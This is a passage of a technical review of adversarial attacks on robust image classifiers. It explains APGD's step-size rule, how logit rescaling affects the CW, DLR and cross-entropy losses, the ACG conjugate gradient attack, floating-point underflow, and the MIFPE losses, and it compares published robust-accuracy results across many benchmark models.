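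The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, N. Under Croce and Hein's rule, the first interval takes up 22% of the run, and each later one is 3% of the run shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. If $d_j$ is the length of interval j as a fraction of the run, so that $d_1$ is 0.22, the rule is

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06), \qquad \text{checkpoint } j = \lceil N\,(d_1 + \dots + d_j) \rceil$$

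where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 100 steps this gives eight checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises in loss needed to pass condition 1 | Smallest possible step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

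Torchattacks also halves the step size when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss. In a run of 100 steps, this affects only the third checkpoint, where 13 rises are needed instead of 12 to avoid this halving. Each image in a batch has its own step size, so one image's can still be 2ε while another's has fallen to ε/8.

Condition 2 covers a case that condition 1 misses. A search may climb for four steps, fall back sharply on the fifth and then repeat. The loss rises in 80% of the steps, so condition 1 leaves the step size unchanged, but the best loss never improves. Condition 2 halves the step size to break the cycle.

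After halving the step size, Auto-PGD resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The CW and DLR losses are positive only for misclassified images, so once the attack has found an adversarial image, the highest-loss image is also adversarial. This is not guaranteed with cross-entropy, so the pseudocode saves adversarial images separately, as Torchattacks does.

The gradient of the loss therefore sets APGD's direction, and the value of the loss determines when the step size shrinks and which image the search returns to. A false improvement in the loss, such as when only the third-largest logit falls under DLR or all the logits shrink under CW, wastes a step in ordinary PGD. In APGD, it can also keep the step size too large or return the search to a poor image.

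### Why a constant scale factor does not change the path

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive constant α does not change the path of ordinary PGD under CW or DLR, because the signs of the gradient stay the same. APGD also compares loss values. The scaling multiplies every CW loss by α, which preserves their order, and leaves DLR losses unchanged. APGD therefore stores the same best image and halves the step at the same checkpoints, so it follows the same path if it starts from the same image.

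This proof assumes exact arithmetic. Torchattacks also adds $10^{-12}$ to the DLR denominator to avoid division by zero, so its version is not perfectly invariant, but this matters only when the gap between the largest and third-largest logits is itself tiny.

Cross-entropy behaves differently when there are three or more classes. Its gradient after the rescaling is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = \alpha \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y)$$

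where $\nabla z_i$ refers to the original logits but the probabilities $p_i$ come from the rescaled ones. The factor in front has no effect on the signs, but α also changes the balance between the wrong classes. Take logits of (3, 2, 1) with the first class true, and a pixel for which the three logits have slopes of 0, +1 and −2. The runner-up and third class pull in opposite directions, with weights in the ratio $e^{2\alpha}$ to $e^{\alpha}$. At α = 1 the total is proportional to 7.39 − 2 × 2.72 = 1.95, so the attacker raises the pixel. At α = 0.1 it is proportional to 1.22 − 2 × 1.11 = −0.99, so the attacker lowers it. CW and DLR raise the pixel in both cases.

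Rescaling can also change which of two images has the higher cross-entropy. For logits of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.3, −5), the losses are about 0.55 and 0.40. After multiplication by 10, they are about 0.00009 and 0.0009, so the second image now has the higher loss, as it does under CW. With only two classes, rescaling cannot change the order, because cross-entropy always increases with the CW loss.

The argument applies only when the factor is the same for every image. If it varies between images, the CW loss can still be misleading, as the one-pixel example in the previous section showed.

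### Tests of APGD against fixed step sizes

Croce and Hein first tested APGD with the cross-entropy loss on four robust models, one for each pairing of a dataset (MNIST or CIFAR-10) with a training method (that of Mądry and colleagues or TRADES, another form of adversarial training). They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, and compared it with APGD runs of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps. On 1,000 test images per model, APGD reached a higher average loss at every run length, and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

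PGD's loss soon stopped rising at every fixed step size except extremely small ones, which did not give better results. APGD's loss rose more slowly in longer runs because the exploratory phase was longer, but it ended higher. So 1,000 steps of PGD at a fixed step size can be a much weaker test than you might expect from the number of steps.

Croce and Hein's second experiment included CW and DLR as well as cross-entropy. For each loss, they compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR.

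This comparison is demanding, because an attacker would need to run all six versions to know which was best for a given model. APGD's gains on individual models were often small, though. With the CW loss, it lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues (2019) from 60.69% to 60.48%. The gains were larger on some MNIST models. With cross-entropy, APGD lowered the robust accuracy of one by Wong and colleagues (2020) from 86.30% to 84.74%.

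Of the six versions, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 did best most often. Compared with it, APGD lowered average robust accuracy by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with CW and 1.94 with DLR. About half of DLR's gain comes from five of the 43 models, and on all five a cruder method beat APGD, so the larger gain may not mean that DLR generally benefits more from adaptive steps.

### When very large steps win

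The cruder method, PGD without momentum and with a fixed step of 2ε, gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD under all three losses on the CIFAR-10 models by Zhang and Wang (2019), Zhang and Xu (2020) and Kim and Wang (2020), and on two models by Wang and Zhang (2019). The results for Zhang and Xu's model are typical. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

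| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε/10 | 71.7 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| PGD, ε/4 | 71.4 | 66.6 | 56.8 |
| PGD, 2ε | 62.5 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| PGD with momentum, ε/10 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 59.1 |
| PGD with momentum, ε/4 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 56.6 |
| PGD with momentum, 2ε | 68.9 | 64.2 | 49.1 |
| APGD | 69.4 | 64.4 | 49.4 |

Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so that ordinary gradient steps fail, and that PGD with very large steps works as an "informed random search". The geometry supports this, because a step of 2ε without momentum moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed set. The gradient determines the next corner, but the steps are too large for the attack to get stuck on a small local peak. AutoAttack also measured robust accuracies for the five models 23 to 40 points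 below those in the original papers, which is another sign of gradient masking.

APGD also starts with steps of 2ε but does worse than PGD with steps of that size. The table suggests that momentum contributes more to this than the halving of the step size, which may begin after 22 steps. Adding momentum to PGD with steps of 2ε raises the robust accuracy by 6.4 points with cross-entropy, 6.3 with CW and 2.4 with DLR, while switching from that to APGD adds less than 0.5 with any loss. The same pattern holds in 14 of the 15 combinations of these five models and three losses. A test of APGD without momentum would show whether this explanation is right.

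On most other models, a step size of 2ε was clearly worse than the smaller steps, so it is a poor default, but it is a useful additional test that takes little computation when a defence might be masking its gradients. For CW and DLR, any version of PGD beat APGD by more than one point only on models where 2ε was the best step size.

### Auto Conjugate Gradient

APGD is still in use. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* kept its step rule and switched only the loss during the run. Other researchers have changed the optimiser. In their own attack, Xie and colleagues replace the checkpoints with a cosine schedule, which shrinks the step size from 2ε towards zero regardless of how the loss behaves. Changing the direction of the steps matters more for the choice between CW and DLR.

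Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, keep APGD's step-size rule but drop its momentum. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) attack steps along the sign of a direction s, which combines the current gradient with the previous direction:

$$s^{(k)} = \nabla L(x^{(k)}) + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}, \qquad \beta^{(k)} = \frac{\langle -\nabla L(x^{(k)}),\, q\rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)},\, q\rangle}, \qquad q = \nabla L(x^{(k-1)}) - \nabla L(x^{(k)})$$

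The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. ACG comes from the conjugate gradient algorithm for linear equations, which finds the minimum of a convex quadratic function of n variables in at most n steps. That guarantee does not hold when the method is applied to a neural network with clipping and sign steps, so the evidence for ACG is experimental.

A constant scale factor α does not affect ACG's path under CW either. It multiplies the numerator and denominator of β by α², so β stays the same, and it multiplies s by α, which does not change the signs.

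Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Both attacks used five runs of 100 steps, the first starting from the centre of the allowed set and the others from random points. ACG found adversarial examples for more images than APGD on 63 models with the CW loss and on all 64 with the DLR loss. Their running times were nearly the same. On one model, five runs took 21 minutes 16 seconds with ACG and 22 minutes 6 seconds with APGD.

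The paper reports the two losses in separate tables, but comparing them shows that the better loss depends on the attack. CW fooled more images than DLR on 62 of the 64 models with APGD, with one tie and one model on which DLR did better, whereas DLR fooled more images on all 64 with ACG. Four of the five models below show this reversal. They are from Carmon and colleagues and Cui and colleagues (2021) on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) on CIFAR-100, and Salman and colleagues (2020) on ImageNet. The fifth, from Ding and colleagues (2020) on CIFAR-10, is the one model on which DLR was already ahead with APGD. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, converted from the published success rates.

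| Model | APGD, CW | APGD, DLR | ACG, CW | ACG, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.41 | 60.65 | 59.97 | 59.86 |
| Cui, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.59 | 55.72 | 53.10 | 53.08 |
| Ding, WideResNet-28-4 | 50.33 | 50.30 | 44.23 | 44.00 |
| Hendrycks, WideResNet-28-10 | 30.50 | 31.63 | 29.49 | 29.27 |
| Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 41.04 | 41.62 | 40.08 | 39.10 |

The differences between the losses are small. Averaged over the 64 models, CW is ahead by about 0.4 points with APGD, and DLR is ahead by about 0.3 points with ACG. These differences are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, although many of the models resemble one another. Which loss is stronger therefore depends on the optimiser, even on this fairly uniform set of models.

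Part of the explanation may be how often each optimiser changes the class it is pushing towards. In the CIFAR-10 attacks with CW, the runner-up class changed at least once for 42.47% of images under ACG but for only 1.36% under APGD, so APGD with CW almost always keeps pushing towards the wrong class that scored highest at the start. For images where ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two ended up pushing towards different classes 96.14% of the time.

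DLR may benefit more than CW from an optimiser that switches classes. When two wrong classes are nearly tied, the DLR gradient widens the lead of the one in front, which makes a poor initial choice harder to undo. A second possible reason for the difference between the losses is that ACG uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. The DLR gradient includes the factor $1/(z_1 - z_3)$, which does not affect a sign step but does affect β, because it varies from image to image. Both explanations are guesses. Yamamura and colleagues counted the class changes for CW and did not set out to explain that difference.

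On the model of Ding and colleagues, almost all the benefit of conjugate directions came from the early, large steps. Using them only while the step size was 2ε, and ordinary gradients afterwards, gave a robust accuracy of 44.23%, the same as with ACG throughout. Reversing the order gave 49.15%, not far below APGD's 50.33%.

ACG also needs negative values of β. Many implementations of the conjugate gradient method set them to zero, but in tests on three models, doing so removed most or all of ACG's advantage over APGD. A negative β subtracts part of the previous direction, so the search can turn away instead of staying at the same edge of the perturbation budget.

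ACG improves an ensemble much less. When Yamamura and colleagues replaced APGD with ACG in the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack, the success rate changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points on seven of eight models and rose by 0.32 on the other. The other attacks in AutoAttack evidently already succeed on most of the images that ACG would add.

A weakness of ACG is that when β is very large, the previous direction outweighs the new gradient, and the next step only repeats or reverses the last one. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduces ReACG, which rescales β to keep it smaller and changes how the step size is controlled. In its experiments, fewer images kept a single runner-up class throughout the attack with ReACG than with ACG, and more went through at least three.

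## What happens when the logits are rescaled: controlled tests and floating-point analysis

In exact arithmetic, multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change the path of a sign-step attack under CW or DLR. Real attacks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits and has no positive number smaller than about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Unlike CW and DLR, cross-entropy can run into both limits on a confident classifier because the softmax uses exponentials.

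### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$$

When the classifier is confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every weight in this formula is close to 0. A sign step does not depend on the length of the gradient, so small weights do no harm unless they round to zero in floating point.

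Let Δ be the gap between the largest logit, which belongs to the true class, and the second-largest. If all the remaining classes are negligible, the probability of the true class is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, so the sum $1+e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to 1 once $e^{-\Delta}$ falls below $2^{-24}$, at a gap of about 16.6. If nine wrong classes were tied for second place, the gap would have to be about 18.8.

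Beyond this point the computed $p_y$ is exactly 1. Code that calculates the true class's weight as $p_y - 1$ gets 0, while the runner-up's weight is still positive, so the attack raises the runner-up's logit without accounting for the effect on the true one. If brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1, the exact gradient is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2, and the attack should darken the pixel. Without the true class's term, the sign is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel and increases the true class's lead. Code that works with the differences $z_i - z_y$ throughout avoids this error.

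The runner-up's weight becomes zero only at a much larger gap. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the threshold at 103.28, where $e^{-\Delta}$ reaches the smallest positive 32-bit number. Some processors treat the smallest of these numbers as zero, which lowers the threshold to about 87. Once all the weights are zero, the sign of every gradient entry is also zero, and PGD leaves the image at its starting point.

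| Number format | Gap at which $p_y$ rounds to 1 | Gap at which the runner-up's weight vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

Yu and Xu plotted these gaps for three CIFAR-10 models. The gaps were below about 1 for a model by Pang and colleagues (2020), which normalises its features and final-layer weights, and no more than 10 for the TRADES model. For the model by Atzmon and colleagues, most gaps were above the 32-bit threshold, and the plot extends to about 25,000. Underflow is therefore a severe problem for this model but does not affect the other two.

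### Dividing one model's logits

Croce and Hein divided all the Atzmon model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. For each divisor, they ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images, with ε = 0.031. The division does not change the classifier's decisions, so its true robust accuracy is the same each time.

With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero on correctly classified images, so PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits was enough to restore the gradient, and PGD then gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. The arithmetic for an image with a logit gap of 5,000 shows why.

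| Logits divided by | Gap | Probability of the runner-up | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | about $10^{-2171}$ | All weights are 0 |
| 10 | 500 | about $10^{-217}$ | All weights are 0 |
| 100 | 50 | about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | $p_y$ rounds to 1, but the runner-up's weight survives |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 0.007 | All weights survive |

Switching to 64-bit arithmetic would not help with this image, since even a gap of 500 is only just within its range.

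A better optimiser does not help either. On the full test set, Croce and Hein attacked the undivided model with six versions of PGD and with APGD, all using the cross-entropy loss. All seven attacks gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%, compared with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Step size and momentum make no difference when the gradient gives no direction. The 2.36-point drop probably came from the attacks' random starting points and from the few images with smaller logit gaps.

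### Whether rescaling can mask the CW gradient

As Croce and Hein suggest, an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the CW gradient. But for a typical gradient entry of 0.01, a constant factor would have to be around $10^{-43}$ or $10^{40}$ to cause underflow or overflow in 32-bit arithmetic. Milder factors can change the last digit of a result, which matters only for entries that are already almost zero.

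The argument is stronger in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504, so tripling logits of around 25,000 would cause an overflow. But the Atzmon model already has enormous logits, and in 32-bit arithmetic CW reduces its robust accuracy to about 40%, which is lower than with DLR.

DLR's main advantage comes when the scale factor varies from image to image. The logit-division experiment does not test this, because each run divides every image's logits by the same factor. A proper test would multiply each image's logits by a factor that depends on the image and then compare the two losses.

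A constant factor also matters if the attack does not take the sign of the gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe such a case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). An attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin (CW) loss. The results differed because the code omitted the sign operation.

Without the sign operation, the length of each step is proportional to the length of the gradient. For a two-class problem with a logit gap of 8, the cross-entropy gradient is the CW gradient multiplied by about 0.0003, so a cross-entropy step is about 3,000 times shorter. CW steps also depend on the scale of the logits, and multiplying the logits by 10 would make them ten times longer. The difference between 8.5% and 32% is therefore poor evidence about how the losses compare in ordinary L-infinity PGD, which removes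 the difference in step length by taking the sign of the gradient.

### Repairs that keep the softmax

DLR handles scale by dropping the softmax. Other attacks keep the softmax, or something close to it, and control the scale of its inputs. The Jitter loss, from *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), rescales the logits to a fixed range before the softmax and adds random noise to the outputs so that the attack tries more classes. The scale-invariant attack of Xu and colleagues (2022) replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the image's features in the last hidden layer and the final-layer weights for that class. The cosine does not depend on the length of either vector, so rescaling the features or the weights has no effect.

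Yu and Xu make a smaller change to cross-entropy. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the gap between the top two:

$$\mathrm{MIFPE}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\Big(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\, y\Big), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

With T set to 1, the largest rescaled logit always exceeds the second-largest by exactly 1. The softmax can no longer saturate, and any constant factor in the logits cancels. The rescaling adds negligible computation.

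The attack treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. This is essential because, if the gradient also accounted for changes in Δ, the rescaled lead would be 1 at every image, and with two classes the loss would be flat. DLR uses the third-largest logit in its denominator to avoid the same problem.

However, because MIFPE holds Δ fixed, it cancels only a constant scale factor, whereas DLR also removes the effect of one that changes with the image. In the earlier one-pixel example with such a changing factor, the logits at the start are (1, 0, −1), so Δ is 1 and MIFPE has the same gradient as cross-entropy. The slopes of the three logits are +1, 0 and −3. Both wrong-class logits fall relative to the true-class logit as the pixel value rises, so MIFPE wrongly lowers the pixel value, as CW does.

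Rescaling by Δ also changes which wrong classes' logits the attack raises. In the examples below, the two wrong classes have logits of 2 and 0, and only the true class's logit varies. Each pair of figures gives the shares of the upward weight that go to the runner-up and the third class.

| Logits (true class first) | Cross-entropy | CW | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1, 0 | 0.56, 0.44 |
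| (4, 2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| (2.1, 2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 |

When the true class has a large lead, MIFPE raises the logits of both wrong classes by similar amounts. As the lead shrinks, it puts more weight on the runner-up, and near the decision boundary its direction is almost the same as CW's. This shift happens even in exact arithmetic, so any improvement from MIFPE could come from the shift rather than from reduced floating-point error.

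### How MIFPE compares with the other losses

Yu and Xu compared four losses on 33 models under an L-infinity budget. They optimised every loss the same way, with 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a step size that fell steadily from 2ε to zero. MIFPE gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 33 models.

The CIFAR-10 models below are by Carmon et al., Pang et al., Rice et al. (2020) and Wong et al. Those for CIFAR-100 are by Hendrycks et al., and those for ImageNet are by Engstrom et al. (2019). The last column gives the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard, from ensembles of attacks that take at least 4,900 steps. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

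| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 61.60 | 60.47 | 60.67 | 59.72 | 59.53 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| Rice, CIFAR-10 | 56.85 | 55.22 | 55.97 | 53.62 | 53.42 |
| Wong, CIFAR-10 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | 32.82 | 30.58 | 31.83 | 29.02 | 28.42 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.60 | 29.22 |

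Across the 18 CIFAR-10 models other than the Atzmon model, robust accuracy under MIFPE was on average 1.1 points lower than under CW, 1.5 lower than under DLR and 2.8 lower than under cross-entropy. It was only 0.2 points above the RobustBench figure, though MIFPE used about a fiftieth of the steps. MIFPE did less well on MNIST. On a model by Ding and colleagues, it left 94.88% robust accuracy, while the RobustBench figure was 91.40%.

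In the same experiment, CW gave lower robust accuracy than DLR on 32 of the 33 models, usually by less than one point. The exception was an MNIST model, on which DLR gave the lower figure by 0.04 points.

The choice of optimiser had little effect on the ranking. Yu and Xu repeated the attack with plain PGD, then added momentum, and then the falling step size. In all three set-ups, MIFPE was 0.7 to 0.8 points ahead of CW and 0.9 to 1.0 points ahead of DLR. The caption names the Atzmon model, but the results match those for TRADES elsewhere in the paper.

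A test with a single gradient step shows how well the rescaling corrects underflow. On the Atzmon model (labelled TRADES in the caption, again apparently by mistake), robust accuracy was 79.83% after one step with cross-entropy and 49.76% after one step with MIFPE. Replacing the original losses in AutoAttack with MIFPE improved the full ensemble only slightly, lowering robust accuracy on the same model from 40.22% to 39.89%.

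### Whether rounding error explains the improvement

Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's advantage largely to smaller floating-point errors, though they accept that such errors are not the only reason attacks fail. They distinguish underflow, where the gradient becomes zero, from ordinary rounding, which leaves a small relative error. In a two-class calculation with 16-bit numbers, the relative error was smallest when the rescaled gap T was about 1. When they attacked the TRADES model with T fixed at various values, the attack was also strongest near T = 1.

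The underflow part of this argument is convincing, but the rounding part is much weaker. Changing T also changes how cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes, so the experiment varies two things at once. Yu and Xu also ran it in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the results followed a similar pattern in all three, except that underflow set in at different points. Rounding errors are roughly four trillion times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so if they caused the failures at moderate values of T, the extra precision should have prevented most of those failures.

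The size of the rounding error supports the same conclusion. For the TRADES model, whose logit gaps do not exceed 10, the true class's weight in the cross-entropy gradient is at least about 0.000045. Rounding near 1 introduces an error of about 0.00000006, roughly 0.1% of that weight. An error this small can reverse the sign of a pixel's gradient only where the terms for different classes almost cancel.

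The results by model are also hard to reconcile with the rounding explanation. Underflow is worst on the Atzmon model, yet MIFPE beats CW by only 0.01 points, or one test image, because CW already avoids underflow. On Pang's model, the logit gaps are too small for saturation, yet MIFPE lowers robust accuracy by 7.6 points compared with cross-entropy. Because the logits are so close, the softmax gives every class a similar probability, and cross-entropy spreads its weight over all the wrong classes. Dividing the logits by a gap below 1 enlarges them and shifts more of the weight to the runner-up.

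Yu and Xu also cite the images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it. Under MIFPE, it fell more smoothly and became negative. They attribute cross-entropy's failure to rounding errors that grow near the decision boundary. But at the boundary the top two classes have equal probabilities, and a weight of that size is easy to store accurately. A simpler explanation is that MIFPE concentrates on the runner-up at this stage, while cross-entropy continues to raise other classes.

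### Whether CW and DLR suffer from ignoring most logits

CW uses two logits for each image and DLR uses at most three, while cross-entropy and MIFPE use all of them. Yu and Xu argue that ignoring the other logits weakens an attack. Their results give this some support, since cross-entropy beat CW on 10 of the 33 models despite its other faults.

They also tested the idea directly on the TRADES model. They multiplied the logits by a factor large enough to make the probabilities of the lowest classes underflow, so that only the top n logits contributed to the cross-entropy gradient. The attack became stronger as n rose from 3 to 10, although the results differed by little more than one percentage point.

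This test does not isolate the number of logits, because the factor has to be larger when n is smaller. With logits of 10, 6, 4 and 3, where the true class is first, the factor has to be about 103.3/(10 − 3), or 14.8, to make the fourth class vanish. The gap between the second and third logits then grows from 2 to about 30, so the third class is still in the calculation but receives less than a trillionth of the runner-up's weight and has almost no influence on the direction. The true class's lead also grows from 4 to about 59, enough for $p_y$ to round to 1 and, in some implementations, for the true class's weight to disappear. The attack could therefore improve because of either the extra logits or the smaller scaling factor.

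The comparison between CW and DLR also suggests that using more logits does not by itself make a loss better. DLR uses one more logit than CW but did worse on 32 of the 33 models. While the image is still correctly classified, DLR lowers the third-largest logit, whereas cross-entropy and MIFPE raise it. If the other logits help, it is probably because raising them keeps several wrong classes close to the true class until one proves easier to push past it. CW raises only the leading wrong class at each step, and DLR also pushes the next one down.

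### Deriving the scaling factor

The choice of T = 1 was empirical. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a factor t* to replace it and call the resulting loss T-MIFPE. While an image is correctly classified, they look at the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits. With the logits multiplied by t/Δ, the size of that part is proportional to

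$$g(t) = \frac{t}{\Delta}\,\big(1 - p_{\pi_1}(t)\big)$$

where $p_{\pi_1}(t)$ is the probability of the leading class after the rescaling. If the absolute error has a fixed upper limit, the relative error is at most that limit divided by a multiple of g(t). The best factor is therefore the one that makes g(t) largest. A small t makes the first term small, and a large t makes the leading class so confident that the second term vanishes.

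With two classes, g(t) is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, so t* is about 1.28. With ten classes, nine of which are tied for second place, t* is about 2.10. In general, t* depends on all the logits, so T-MIFPE recalculates it before every step.

The weak point in Yu and colleagues' derivation is its fixed limit on the absolute error, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers. Floating-point numbers have a roughly constant relative precision, so a weight of $10^{-20}$ normally has an absolute error far below $2^{-23}$. A fixed limit is reasonable for the subtraction $p_y - 1$, where the rounding happens close to 1, but not for the other weights. The derivation therefore supports a moderate value of t but does not prove that t* gives the most accurate gradient, let alone the strongest attack.

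After the image is misclassified, T-MIFPE uses a different rule, which raises t to the underflow threshold of 103.28 if the true class ranks second. The softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the leading wrong class, and the gradient points in almost the same direction as the CW gradient. This increases the model's confidence in the wrong class but not the success rate, because the attack has already succeeded on that image.

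Yu and colleagues compared the losses on 25 models under an L-infinity budget, again with 100 steps. T-MIFPE gave lower robust accuracy than DLR on all 25 models, and lower than CW and cross-entropy on all but one model each. CW's was lower by 0.05 points on the Atzmon model, and cross-entropy's by 0.01 points on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues. T-MIFPE barely improved on plain MIFPE. It did better on 20 models, tied on three and did worse on the two ImageNet models. The largest gain was 0.19 points, and a typical gain was 0.01 to 0.03 points, or one to three images out of 10,000.

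Plain MIFPE's results changed by more than this between the two papers. On a CIFAR-100 model by Rice and colleagues, its robust accuracy was 19.16% in the 2023 paper and 19.40% in the 2025 paper, which reports using a cosine schedule for the step size. T-MIFPE scored 19.34%, which beat the new run of MIFPE but not the old one. The figures for cross-entropy, CW and DLR are identical in both papers on every shared model, despite the reported change of schedule. Yu and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper, in which case the comparison with CW and DLR does not use exactly the same optimiser. This is unlikely to affect the overall ranking, since T-MIFPE leads CW by about one percentage point on many of these models.

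## Head-to-head tests on large sets of robust classifiers

How CW and DLR compare depends heavily on the classifiers tested. Croce and Hein ran both losses on 43 defences published by 2020, many of them much weaker than their inventors had claimed, and DLR gave the lower average robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues ran both on 29 leading RobustBench models in 2024, and PGD did better with CW than with DLR on 28. Both studies used 100-step runs of PGD and APGD, so most of the disagreement comes from the difference in models.

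### The 43 models of 2020

Of the 43 models, 31 classify CIFAR-10, nine MNIST, two CIFAR-100 and one ImageNet. Croce and Hein ran every attack on the full test set of 10,000 images, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000. With APGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for CW and 48.53% for DLR. DLR therefore appears to be stronger than CW by almost one percentage point.

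On individual models, however, CW was usually the stronger attack. It gave the lower robust accuracy on 31 models, and DLR did so on eight. Both reached 0% on one model, and they were within one percentage point of each other on the remaining three. The figures below are robust accuracies, in per cent, for the seven CIFAR-10 models with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

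| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. (2019) | 61.47 | 60.48 | 60.64 | 59.53 |
| Alayrac et al. (2019) | 59.86 | 61.13 | 62.03 | 56.03 |
| Hendrycks et al. (2019) | 57.00 | 56.20 | 56.96 | 54.92 |
| Rice et al. (2020) | 56.76 | 55.07 | 55.72 | 53.42 |
| Qin et al. (2019) | 55.45 | 54.99 | 55.46 | 52.84 |
| Engstrom et al. (2019) | 51.52 | 51.94 | 52.65 | 49.25 |
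| Kumari et al. (2019) | 51.56 | 50.88 | 51.68 | 49.12 |

CW beats DLR on all seven models, by 0.64 points on average. Cross-entropy beats both on two of them. Accuracy under AutoAttack is on average 2.2 points lower than under CW, so on these models the adversarial images that both losses miss affect measured accuracy more than the choice between the two losses does.

### Where DLR's lead comes from

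DLR's better average comes from five CIFAR-10 models: those by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Kim and Wang, and two by Wang and Zhang. These are the models on which PGD with steps of 2ε beat APGD under every loss, a sign of gradient masking.

| Model | CW | DLR | DLR's lead | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang (2019) | 51.6 | 49.0 | 2.6 | 36.6 |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 64.4 | 49.4 | 15.0 | 36.5 |
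| Kim and Wang (2020) | 53.0 | 48.4 | 4.6 | 34.2 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), first model | 54.7 | 40.3 | 14.4 | 29.4 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), second model | 63.8 | 36.6 | 27.2 | 26.9 |

DLR leads by a total of about 64 points on these five models, while CW leads by a total of about 24 points on the other 38. Excluding the five reverses the order of the averages, which become 48.4% for CW and 49.0% for DLR.

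Even on these five models, where DLR beats CW by a wide margin, it remains far from the best known result. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 10 to 14 points lower than under DLR on each model. Testing with DLR alone would therefore have overestimated the robustness of all five, though by less than testing with CW alone.

Dropping models because of their results is questionable, since leaving out CW's best results would favour DLR. It is fairer to split the models using information from outside the comparison, such as the gap between AutoAttack's robust accuracy and the figure in each model's original paper. AutoAttack's figure was more than 10 points lower for 13 of the 43 models. For the other 30, it was at most 10 points lower or, in one case, slightly higher.

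| Group | Models | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
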